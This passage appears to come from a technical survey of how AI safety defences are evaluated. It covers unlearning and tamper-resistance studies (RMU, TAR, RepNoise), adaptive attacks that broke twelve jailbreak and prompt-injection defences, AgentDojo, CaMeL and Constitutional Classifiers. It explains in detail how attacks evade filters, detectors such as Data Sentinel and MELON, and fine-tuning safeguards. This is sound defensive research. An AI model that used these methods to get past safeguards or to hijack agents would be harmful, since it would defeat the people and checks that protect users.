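The prefix attack also explains why GCG had failed against RMU. When a model trained with RMU detects a hazardous topic, its activations fill with noise, which disrupts a standard GCG search. Łucki and colleagues adapted GCG so that the prefix kept the model from recognising the topic. GCG's earlier failure had therefore made RMU look more robust than it was, much as gradient masking does with image classifiers.

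These figures measure knowledge, not the ability to help someone. The prefixes that recovered the most accuracy did not always restore the RMU model's ability to hold a conversation, and when the model did answer in full sentences, it was often wrong and overconfident.

### Removal and suppression

Under the strictest definition, a model has unlearned data if nobody can distinguish it from a model trained without that data. Suppression leaves the knowledge in the weights and only stops the model from expressing it, as alignment training did with ChatGPT's memorised text. A model can score 25% on WMDP after either unlearning or suppression.

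An attack that adds no relevant information can distinguish knowledge that was removed from knowledge that was only hidden. If a model fails a question but answers it after someone disables a few weights or trains it on unrelated text, the answer must have been in the model all along. Łucki and colleagues therefore count unlearning as unsuccessful if even one such attack recovers substantial accuracy. They cite a similar result from Deeb and Roger, who retrained models on some of the forgotten facts after unlearning and found that other facts with no direct connection to them also came back.

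The test can prove that a model still has the knowledge it was meant to unlearn, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The model trained with NPO never scored above 53% under the small datasets and the other attacks, which Łucki and colleagues saw as a sign of deeper unlearning. But fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples recovered the rest of the knowledge, so the smaller attacks had been too weak to reveal it. NPO also lowered the model's MMLU score by six points.

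### Training against simulated fine-tuning

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) trained a model to resist fine-tuning that would undo unlearning. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), applies the idea of adversarial training to a model's weights. Several members of the team, including Hendrycks and Zou, were at the Center for AI Safety or Gray Swan AI.

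TAR starts with an unlearning step similar to RMU. It then repeats a cycle 750 times. It fine-tunes the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures how well the attack has worked on other hazardous text. It then goes back to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them so that the attack would have worked less well. In symbols, TAR looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

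$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the loss after a simulated attack, averaged over several kinds of attack. The second preserves the model's general abilities. Calculating exactly how a change in $\theta$ would alter the result of 64 training steps takes too much computation, so TAR approximates this. It writes the attacked weights as $\theta + \Delta$, treats $\Delta$ as fixed, and applies the gradient calculated at $\theta + \Delta$ to $\theta$.

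The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ proved important. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to make the attacker's own training loss as high as possible. The model learned to make that loss explode in the first few steps, after which it fell quickly and the attack succeeded. They then used entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

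$H$ reaches its maximum of 11.76 when all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. An attacker wants the model to give the right token a high probability, which is impossible while entropy stays near that maximum. Maximising entropy after the attack kept the attacker's loss high through all 64 simulated steps.

The first version of the paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and tested 28 attacks. The revised version tests 26 attacks on a Llama 3 8B model. The protected model's accuracy on the biology questions averaged 35.2% after an attack, compared with 64.9% for RMU and 70.5% for the unprotected model. The protection also lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions outside the hazardous subject from 67.3% to 54.7%.

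Tamirisa and colleagues also made a version that protects refusals instead of removing knowledge, but it was much weaker. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama 3 and 84.8% for a model with circuit breakers.

### Running the same attacks again

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-tested TAR and a second defence, RepNoise. The team came from Princeton and Google and included Carlini, Nasr and three of the researchers who had attacked RMU. RepNoise, by Rosati and colleagues, pushes a model's representations of harmful questions and answers towards random noise. Its developers had reported that a protected Llama 2 model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples.

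Qi and colleagues mostly kept to attacks that each defence's developers claimed it could resist. Their smallest change was to shuffle the training examples, which the RepNoise code had kept in the same order in every run. They ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, which set the size of the training steps, the most successful run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. For TAR, they repeated three attacks from the original paper. Two had reportedly failed completely and one had raised accuracy to about 45%, but in the most successful of five runs each exceeded 60%. The developers had not misreported anything, since their figures fell within the range of the new ones, but they had counted only one attempt when an attacker can make several.

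Attacks on both defences also became more consistent when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' own training code with a widely used library. A learning-rate schedule that began with smaller steps turned an attack on TAR that sometimes failed into one that reliably recovered most of the accuracy. TAR made the gradients extremely large at the start of fine-tuning, so larger first updates wrecked the model. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen entropy so that the defence would not depend on the first few steps, but it still seemed to depend on them against longer attacks.

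Even without an attack, scores depended on how the questions were asked. The first published TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions into Llama 3's normal chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers, the model scored over 45%. A corrected model no longer had this weakness, but it was oversensitive to harmless biology questions. It also did worse than the original Llama 3 on a range of ordinary tasks and answered some harmful requests that the original had refused.

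Both defences also failed the test for removal. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's harmful answers, and fine-tuning on TAR's own retain set restored most of the TAR model's accuracy on the biology questions.

### Which claims to avoid

Qi and colleagues advise developers not to claim that a method has made a model "unlearn" something just because the model scores low on a benchmark. They say developers should first test the model with different question formats and after fine-tuning it on unrelated data. They also advise against claiming general durability after testing only a narrow set of attacks. A narrow claim can still be useful. For example, a TL-15 rating on a burglary-resistant safe certifies only that it will withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

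They also object to averaging results across attacks. Of the 28 attacks in the first TAR paper, 20 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, a method that needs little compute because it trains a small number of added weights, and both broke the defence. Suppose 26 attacks leave accuracy at 28% and two raise it to 65%. The average is about 31%, which makes the defence look successful, but an attacker would use one of the two that work, so a security claim should report the worst case.

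Tamirisa and colleagues accepted much of this in their revised paper. They traced the problem with the chat format to their retain set, which had accidentally included a good deal of hazardous material. The problem disappeared after they cleaned the data and retrained. They also found that their data-loading software had overridden their random seeds, so their tests had used only orderings already used in training. After fixing this, they confirmed that results varied at 1,000 steps, but at 500 steps the protection was consistent across orderings for nearly all their attacks. They now claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" and report averages over three seeds, though their main results are still averaged over all the attacks.

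The re-tests do not settle the narrower claim, because Qi and colleagues fine-tuned TAR for 1,000 steps. But in the revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance to methods such as LoRA varies. They also showed that they could repair a particular weakness by adding one troublesome type of attack to the training, which reduced accuracy after that attack from 58.7% to 29.7%. This improvement suggests that the defence works best against attacks its developers have thought of. Tamirisa and colleagues say that tamper resistance raises an attacker's initial costs, but that attackers can eventually get around it.

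The RepNoise developers had said in their original paper that high learning rates could break the defence. Qi and colleagues checked their implementations of RepNoise and TAR with the developers of each, and used the corrected TAR model at its developers' request.

### Why weights make testing harder

An attacker limited to prompts can vary only the wording, but one with the weights can also choose the training data, its order, the learning rate and its schedule, the optimizer, the number of steps, and which weights to train. The biology attacks listed in the TAR paper draw on four kinds of data, four optimizers, three learning rates, three schedules, three batch sizes and two ways of choosing the weights. These options combine into 864 possible attacks, of which the paper tested 26. Running all 864 five times each would take 4,320 training runs and would still omit the schedule that Qi and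 colleagues found most reliable.

An attack that fails because of a bad setting looks the same as a successful defence. This was also true for image classifiers, but their evaluators could rely on a fixed model and a standard test such as AutoAttack. Fine-tuning attacks are also slower to run, which discourages testers from repeating them. Some closed models present the same difficulty, because companies such as OpenAI have let customers fine-tune them.

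### Attacks without fine-tuning

Defences built to resist fine-tuning may leave models vulnerable to other attacks. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained refusal versions of TAR and of SEAM, a defence designed so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the model's general abilities. They then removed the refusal direction from each model's activations, which requires no training.

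On BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, this attack raised the success rate on a Llama 3.1 8B model from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR. Without either defence, the rate was 85%. These figures count a request as broken if any of 96 attack variants worked. When Kuo and colleagues allowed only one variant, chosen beforehand using other requests, the rate was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR. SEAM failed against an attack that takes little effort, while TAR made the attack considerably harder. Neither result refutes the TAR paper, which claimed resistance only to fine-tuning and reported weak results for refusals. Kuo and colleagues also added the new attack to the training of both defences, which reduced its success by 10% to 20%.

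*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete standard, since people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources. WMDP accuracy remains a common measure of unlearning. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for instance, reports lower accuracy with its new method than with RMU on the biology and cybersecurity questions. A low score alone does not show whether the knowledge is gone.

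### Filtering the training data

The surest way to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model is to filter documents containing it out of the training data. An attacker who later fine-tunes the model then has to supply the missing knowledge, instead of just removing whatever suppresses it. But some hazardous documents will slip through the filter, and the developer must decide what to exclude before an expensive training run. Even a model that has never learned a subject may be able to use a document about it that an attacker provides.

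*Deep Ignorance* (2025) claims that filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, and tests them against up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. This is twice the number first claimed for TAR and 20 times the 500 steps used in the revised tests, though steps are only a rough measure of an attacker's effort. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps cost about $200.

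A budget of $200 is small for anyone seriously trying to build a weapon. Resistance at that level would still be an advance on defences that ten harmless examples can undo, but it would be weak evidence that a model could resist an attacker who spends a hundred times as much or finds a more efficient method. The models were also relatively small. Each training step costs more on a larger model, but a larger model might need fewer steps to relearn a subject, and the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the two effects combine.

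## Twelve published defences tested with adaptive attacks, 2025

The re-tests of circuit breakers, RMU and TAR each covered one or two defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve, some designed to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never worked. Nasr and colleagues got past all twelve, and against most of them their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

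The paper's fourteen authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and several smaller organisations, and some of them were attacking their own or their colleagues' work. Chawin Sitawarin of Google DeepMind had co-written the paper on StruQ, one of the twelve defences, and another of the twelve was a Google product. David Wagner, who had broken ten detectors with Carlini in 2017, had helped to build StruQ and a third target, MetaSecAlign. MATS, a programme that trains AI-safety researchers, lists the paper under the name of its fellow Sander Schulhoff. Nasr and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

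### Fixed lists and borrowed attacks

By 2020 nearly every paper on an image defence included an adaptive attack, though many of the attacks were poor. Researchers working on language models had largely dropped this practice. Many developers tested their defences on a fixed set of jailbreaks or injections that had worked on older models. Others ran a published attack such as GCG with little computing power and without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues called the state of evaluation "strictly worse" than it had been in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier.

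Testing on a fixed list of attacks is especially misleading when the developers built the defence from similar lists. If a model was trained on known injections, a test on more of the same kind mostly measures how well it learned to recognise them. Attackers will look for unfamiliar cases, so handling only familiar ones well is a more serious weakness in a defence than in other areas of machine learning, where a system with that weakness is still of some use.

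Nasr and colleagues trace the problem to the field's history. In ordinary computer security, people find most serious attacks by studying a system, and software only assists them. Image classifiers were an exception, because programs break them better than people do. Researchers who then turned to language models wrongly expected automated attacks to work as well as they had on image classifiers.

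In their own tests, Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, and left the question of how much computation that takes to later research. They accept that a defence can be secure because it is computationally hard to break, as encryption is, but only if an attack would need more computation than current technology can provide. They would not count a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in 24 hours.

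### Four kinds of attacker

All the attacks in the study follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by trying them on the target, selects the most promising, and updates the method of producing new ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop with gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and people, choosing for each defence the attacks they thought most likely to work. They used a gradient attack, GCG, against only one defence, and consider such attacks still too unreliable to recommend.

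For reinforcement learning, the attacker was a language model without safety training. The researchers gave it the part of each paper that described the defence. In each session it proposed an attack, saw the defended system's reply and a score, and tried again, five times in all. The best of the five scores counted. After 32 sessions on the same case, a training algorithm called GRPO adjusted the attacker's weights to make the better attempts more likely. In its standard form, GRPO judges a session with score $r_i$ against the average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$ of the whole group:

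$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Suppose 31 sessions score 0 and one scores 1. The average is 0.031 and the standard deviation 0.174, so the successful session gets a weight of about +5.6 and each of the others about −0.2. A single success therefore has a large effect on what the attacker tries next. This may explain the results against Data Sentinel, one of the twelve defences, where the attacker made no progress at first but improved rapidly after finding a few texts that partly worked.

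The search attack keeps a pool of earlier attempts. At each step it shows a selection of them to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes eight new versions. A second language model rates each attempt from 1 to 10 and comments on it, so the search has feedback to use even while every attempt is failing. The pool keeps the best attempts of various lengths and kinds, which stops the search from settling on one idea too early. The attack was limited to 800 queries to the target per case.

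The human attackers took part in an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They wrote text that an AI agent would come across during its work, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. They did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. Shorter successful texts earned more points, so participants had a reason to keep revising after their first success.

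### AgentDojo

Eight of the twelve defences were meant to protect AI agents from prompt injection, and Nasr and colleagues tested these on *AgentDojo*, a set of simulated applications. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built it at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, in a team that included Tramèr, who also worked on the 2025 study. It has four environments: an office with e-mail and calendar, a Slack messaging workspace, a travel agency and a bank. An agent gets an ordinary request, such as counting the day's appointments, and carries it out by calling tools that read and change the environment. The attacker controls some of the text that the tools return, such as the body of an e-mail, and tries to make the agent do something else, such as forward a security code.

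AgentDojo pairs every user request with every attacker goal in the same environment. The office environment has 40 requests and 6 goals, which makes 240 cases. Slack adds 105, travel 140 and banking 144, for a total of 629. By 2026 there were over 900 cases, according to Hofer and colleagues.

A short program checks whether an attack has worked by comparing the environment before and after the agent's run. If the goal was to send an e-mail to the attacker, it checks whether the agent sent one. Earlier tests had often used a language model as the judge, which is risky here because an injection that takes over the agent might take over the judge too. A second program checks whether the agent did what the user asked. AgentDojo can therefore measure how useful an agent is without an attack, how useful it remains under attack, and how often the attacker's goal is met.

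In 2024 a simple fixed attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o, then the most useful model available to the team for detailed tests. The attack addressed the model and the user by name. It succeeded in 45.8% of cases when it used no names, but in only 23.2% when it got the user's name wrong. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after accepting it.

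Debenedetti and colleagues included only a few simple attacks in AgentDojo and designed it so that others could add stronger ones. Several teams nevertheless used AgentDojo to show how strong their defences were, and MetaSecAlign's developers reported that the included attacks succeeded only 2% of the time.

### Defences based on prompts and on training

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change only the text that the model receives. Spotlighting adds markers to the prompt that separate trusted text from the rest, and tells the model how to treat each part. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model keeps following it. Debenedetti and colleagues had already predicted that such repetition would probably not withstand an adaptive attack.

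The table shows results, in percent, for these two defences and five others on 80 AgentDojo cases. The fixed attack comes with AgentDojo. The last column gives the share of ordinary requests that the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Requests completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
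| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

In their summary, Nasr and colleagues write that fixed attacks succeeded against the two prompting defences as little as 1% of the time, while their own search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% comes from using Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model its developers had already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting made almost no difference even to the fixed attack. The search succeeded 99% of the time in both settings.

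The fixed attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search broke the undefended model in 75% of cases. Spotlighting, a prompting defence, lowered the search's success rate to 47%, an exception to the researchers' conclusion that such defences add no robustness. They believe a larger search budget would raise the figures for this model, but they did not test this. They ran the search only once per case, although results varied a good deal between runs.

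The successful attacks often presented the attacker's task as a step needed to complete the user's task. Reminding the model of the user's request does not help against these attacks, because the model treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

RPO, the third prompting defence, targets jailbreaks. Its developers used gradients to find a protective text that makes a model refuse a collection of known attacks. On HarmBench requests, attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded against it 98% of the time, and GCG attacks 96%.

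Three more defences train the model on examples of attacks. The reinforcement-learning attack defeated circuit breakers on every HarmBench request. StruQ and MetaSecAlign teach a model to ignore instructions inside data. StruQ's developers had measured whether an attacker could make the model output a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. The new attack did this in every case tested, mostly by imitating instructions from the system's operator.

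The search succeeded against MetaSecAlign 96% of the time, compared with the 2% reported in the original paper. MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B, so comparing the two models isolates the effect of the training. The training lowered the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but it lowered the search's success rate only from 100% to 96%. It also raised the median number of queries before the search first succeeded from 14 to 37.

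Researchers working on images had learned the same lesson. Adversarial training had worked there only when developers kept generating new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

### Filters and secret checks

A filter is a separate program that inspects text and blocks whatever looks like an attack, without changing the agent's model. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained to distinguish harmless text from known attacks. Model Armor is a commercial Google service whose workings are not public. The search attack had access to each filter's verdict and confidence score. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded at least 90% of the time against every filter except PIGuard, where it succeeded 71% of the time. The Protect AI figure excludes goals that were impossible because the filter wrongly flagged the secret the attacker wanted as an attack and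 removed it.

Many successful injections looked like ordinary office notes about company procedure. A filter strict enough to stop them would also stop many genuine notes. PIGuard and Protect AI already blocked so much harmless text that the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary requests, down from 74%. Few users would accept that loss in exchange for PIGuard's better result, and a version tuned to block less harmless text might be easier to break.

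The last two defences, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on the attacker not knowing how they detect attacks. Data Sentinel first gives the suspicious text to a separate model and tells it to repeat a secret key and ignore everything else. If that model does not return the key, the text has probably diverted it, and the system rejects the text. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested it with two simple tasks, judging the sentiment of a text and detecting spam, and tried to make the protected model do one when the user had asked for the other. Their attack redefined the task instead of telling the model to abandon it. The separate model still returned the key, and the protected model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

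MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the material that the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction for it must have come from that material, and MELON raises an alarm. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, because it happened to find texts that worked only in the first run. When the attacker knew the design, the rate rose to 95%, and the search soon found injections that behaved differently if the agent was writing a summary.

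MELON's secret is the wording of the request in its second run, which a developer can easily change at any time, as the 2019 guidance requires. But the attack relied on the second run asking for a summary, which is part of the published design.

### People against the search

The contest covered five of the defences, and participants defeated every challenge. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. Nasr and colleagues compared participants with the search on the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both had attempted. At least one participant succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them.

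The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred worked on each case independently, while the search had one run. Only three participants tried all 29 cases. The best succeeded in 75%, about two cases more than the search, and the search beat the other two. The results suggest that a crowd finds attacks that one automated run misses, and that a developer who could use only one of the two methods would overestimate a defence. They do not show that a typical person is better than the search.

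The contest also measured the share of all submissions that succeeded with and without a defence, though the study gives these figures little attention. On one office task, 11.1% of submissions worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning and no defence, but only 0.4% worked with MELON in place. On GPT-5 with little reasoning, MELON did not lower the success rate (1.9% without it and 2.4% with it). On one Slack task, success against the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Each figure comes from a single task and mixes experts with beginners and with people who may have submitted the same text repeatedly. Still, MELON's result on Gemini shows how a defence can count as broken because an attack succeeded, yet stop nearly all attempts.

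### How much effort a fair test allows

Nasr and colleagues kept to each defence's original test where they could, so the models, tasks, attacks and even the definition of success differ, and the success rates cannot be used to rank the twelve defences. They say the numbers are not necessarily comparable. Their stated aim was to show how misleading current evaluations are, and one successful attack method is enough to do that.

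In a review of jailbreak research on AI agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should measure how much a defence improves on the undefended model, because recent models already refuse many harmful requests. By this measure, Spotlighting gained one percentage point on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 28 on GPT-5 Mini. Mia, Wu and colleagues also found that a filter can make an agent's final answer safe even after the agent's planning, memory or tool use has gone wrong.

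*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* criticises the assumption of ample computing power and calls the amounts that Nasr and colleagues used unrealistic. This may be fair for reinforcement learning, which retrains a language model for each attack, but it is less convincing for the search. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of the search's successes came within 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence, and it seldom improved after 200. The paper's own comparison allowed each attack 512 replies from the target per request.

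Feedback may matter more to an attacker than computing power. The search learned from the agent's replies and the filters' confidence scores. Someone who hides instructions in a web page usually sees neither, although they could practise on their own copy of a publicly sold product. A jailbreaker sees the replies, but a company that monitors its service can notice hundreds of failed attempts from one account and close it. The study provides little evidence about attackers who get only a few tries and no feedback, as is the case for many real attackers of a deployed filter. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters stop unsophisticated attackers and are worth using as one part of a broader defence.

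But they doubt that adding more filters solves the problem. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, are more optimistic about combining defences. They examined 19 jailbreak attacks and 15 defences and found that well-chosen combinations made models much safer with little loss of quality. Their attackers used existing methods without adapting them to the combinations, and had 5 to 80 queries per request, depending on the type of attack. The main tests of the defences used Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two old and easily broken models.

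The two papers disagree less than it seems, because some of the figures in *The Attacker Moves Second* also come from combined defences. Against plain Llama 3.3 70B, the search always succeeded, with a median of 14 queries. Against MetaSecAlign, the hardened version of the same model, with PIGuard in front of it, the search succeeded in 64% of cases, with a median of 93 queries when it did. The combined defence helped, but it still failed in most cases, and the agent completed only 38% of ordinary requests, compared with 57% for the plain model.

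In *SoK*, a review of jailbreak attacks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) object to success rate itself as a measure. They point out that an attack with a high success rate may not work when repeated, and that two attacks with the same rate may exploit different weaknesses. They propose seven measures for attacks and three for defences, including stability between runs and transfer to other models.

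### Towards a standard attack

If every defence needs its own attack, few developers will test theirs well. *All you need to break LLMs* therefore offers its trained attacker, called Indirect Harmfulness Optimization, as a step towards an AutoAttack for jailbreaks. The attacking model writes several prompts for a request, and a judge model scores how harmful the replies are. The program then pairs a prompt $p^+$ that scored high with a prompt $p^-$ that scored low, and training minimises

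$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(p^+)}{\pi_0(p^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(p^-)}{\pi_0(p^-)}\right]\right)$$

averaged over all pairs. Here $\pi_\theta(p)$ is the probability that the attacking model now gives to a prompt, and $\pi_0(p)$ is the probability it gave before training. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the training holds the model near its starting point. The loss falls when the better prompt becomes more likely relative to the worse one. The improved model then writes new prompts, and the cycle repeats. No gradient has to pass through the target, so the method also works on a system with filters.

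Nasr and colleagues distinguish this "adapting" attack, which adjusts itself to the target's replies, from an adaptive one, which requires a person who has studied the defence. An adapting attack is much easier to repeat, and the trained attacker also worked on 40 requests it had not seen in training. But AutoAttack had made the image defence k-Winners-Take-All look partly effective when it was useless, and a standard jailbreak attack could also make a defence look stronger than it is. Nasr and colleagues therefore warn developers not to treat any automated attack, including their own, as a target to beat.

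In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested prompt injection by replacing the fixed list with an attacking language model that reads each reply and changes its approach over several rounds. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios. The attacker's first attempt succeeded between 0 and 1% of the time, so a test limited to first attempts would have found almost no problems.

Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, was more pessimistic than the researchers, who hoped that better evaluation would lead to reliable defences. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) wrote that he did not expect such defences any time soon, given how thoroughly the attacks had defeated those tested. He recommended limiting what an agent may do, as in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*. The rule covers three properties of an agent, which are that it can process untrusted input, that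 it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and that it can change things or communicate with the outside. Until injections can be reliably detected, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session, unless a person supervises it.

### CaMeL

Some of the researchers who broke the twelve defences had already built a defence that limits an agent in a similar way. Debenedetti, Carlini, Tramèr and others presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). They assumed that an injection may fool the language model and designed CaMeL to restrict what can happen as a result.

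AgentDojo's tests in 2024 included an early version of this idea, a simple defence called a tool filter. The model chose the tools it needed before reading any untrusted text. An agent asked to summarise e-mails, for example, would keep the tool for reading them and give up the one for sending them. This lowered the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%. The filter could not help in the 17% of cases where the tools for the user's request were also enough for the attacker's goal, or when the agent had to read something before it could know what to do next.

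CaMeL also builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model talks to the user and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, without reading them. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a flaw that the CaMeL team found in this design. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can't give the agent a new task, but can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so that the agent sends the document there.

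To prevent this, CaMeL keeps track of where each piece of data came from. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of the language Python. For a request to find Bob's address in the latest e-mail and remind him of a meeting, the program might be

```
message = get_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", message)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
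```

A special interpreter runs the program line by line and labels every value with its source and who may read it. The team calls these labels capabilities. Here `message` is untrusted because it comes from outside, and so is `address`, because the program derived it from `message`. The interpreter checks a security policy before each action. If the policy allows e-mail only to trusted recipients and the address is not already on the user's list, the interpreter stops at the third line and asks the user to approve the address.

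An injection in the e-mail can therefore change the value of `address`, but it cannot add a line to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the e-mail. The false address also cannot receive anything that the policy forbids. The CaMeL team claims "strong guarantees against unintended actions and data exfiltration", which come from the interpreter and do not depend on how well a model recognises attacks. Willison considers this the main advance. He argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is of little use in security, since attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

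Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their tests. Five of the researchers, including Carlini and Tramèr, had helped build CaMeL, so the omission deserves scrutiny. They explained that in most of their AgentDojo cases the attack was bound to fail, because the system's plan did not depend on the injected text. This follows from the design, so rewording the attack would not help. A useful test would need cases in which the attacker can gain by altering data that a legitimate plan passes along, or by exploiting a careless policy.

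Researchers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a paper on groups of agents that pass information to one another, reports that on AgentDojo CaMeL is far more secure than the tool filter, Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, at a "comparatively modest utility cost". Nasr and colleagues write that defences such as CaMeL suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do. The loss probably depends on the request. The privileged model can plan a reminder to Bob in advance, but it can't plan ahead if the user asks the agent to carry out whatever tasks are in today's e-mails. Researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft, ETH Zurich and elsewhere openly accept less usefulness in exchange for security. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes their designs, which deliberately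 keep agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

CaMeL's users also have to write security policies and keep them up to date, and the system has to ask for approval when a policy does not settle the matter. People who see such requests all day tend to approve everything, which removes the protection. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing e-mail while jet-lagged. The CaMeL team lists these burdens among the reasons why prompt injection is still not fully solved.

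Some attacks need no forbidden action. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that quarantining the model that reads untrusted text does not help if the attacker only wants to falsify the result. When a user asks for a hotel recommendation, a hotel can hide an instruction in its listing that makes the quarantined model choose it every time. The program runs as planned and no private data leaves the system, but the user gets bad advice. CaMeL offers no protection against jailbreaks either, because it treats the user's request as trusted.

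## Constitutional Classifiers, bug bounties and the cost of a jailbreak

AI companies rely heavily on filters to stop users who want help with a weapon. Nasr and colleagues had broken several filters trained on known attacks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built filters for a few especially dangerous subjects and paid outsiders to attack the filters.

### Filters trained from written rules

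*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version of the classifiers. Each is a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a text is harmful. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules on which kinds of content to allow and which to block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

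The developers use the rules to generate training data. A language model without safety training writes requests for every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers add a large set of harmless texts so that the classifier doesn't learn to block everything related to a forbidden subject. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new data.

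One classifier checks the user's input and another checks the answer. Chatbots display text as they write it, so the output classifier can't wait for the end. It gives a score after every token, and the system cuts the answer off once a score passes a threshold. In training, each answer has a single label $y$, which is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The classifier learns to predict that label from every partial answer:

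$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y,\, p_k)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $p_k$ is the predicted probability of harm after $k$ of them. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ grows as $p_k$ moves away from $y$. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the classifier practising ordinary next-token prediction, which steadies the training. If $s_k$ is the classifier's raw score after token $k$, then

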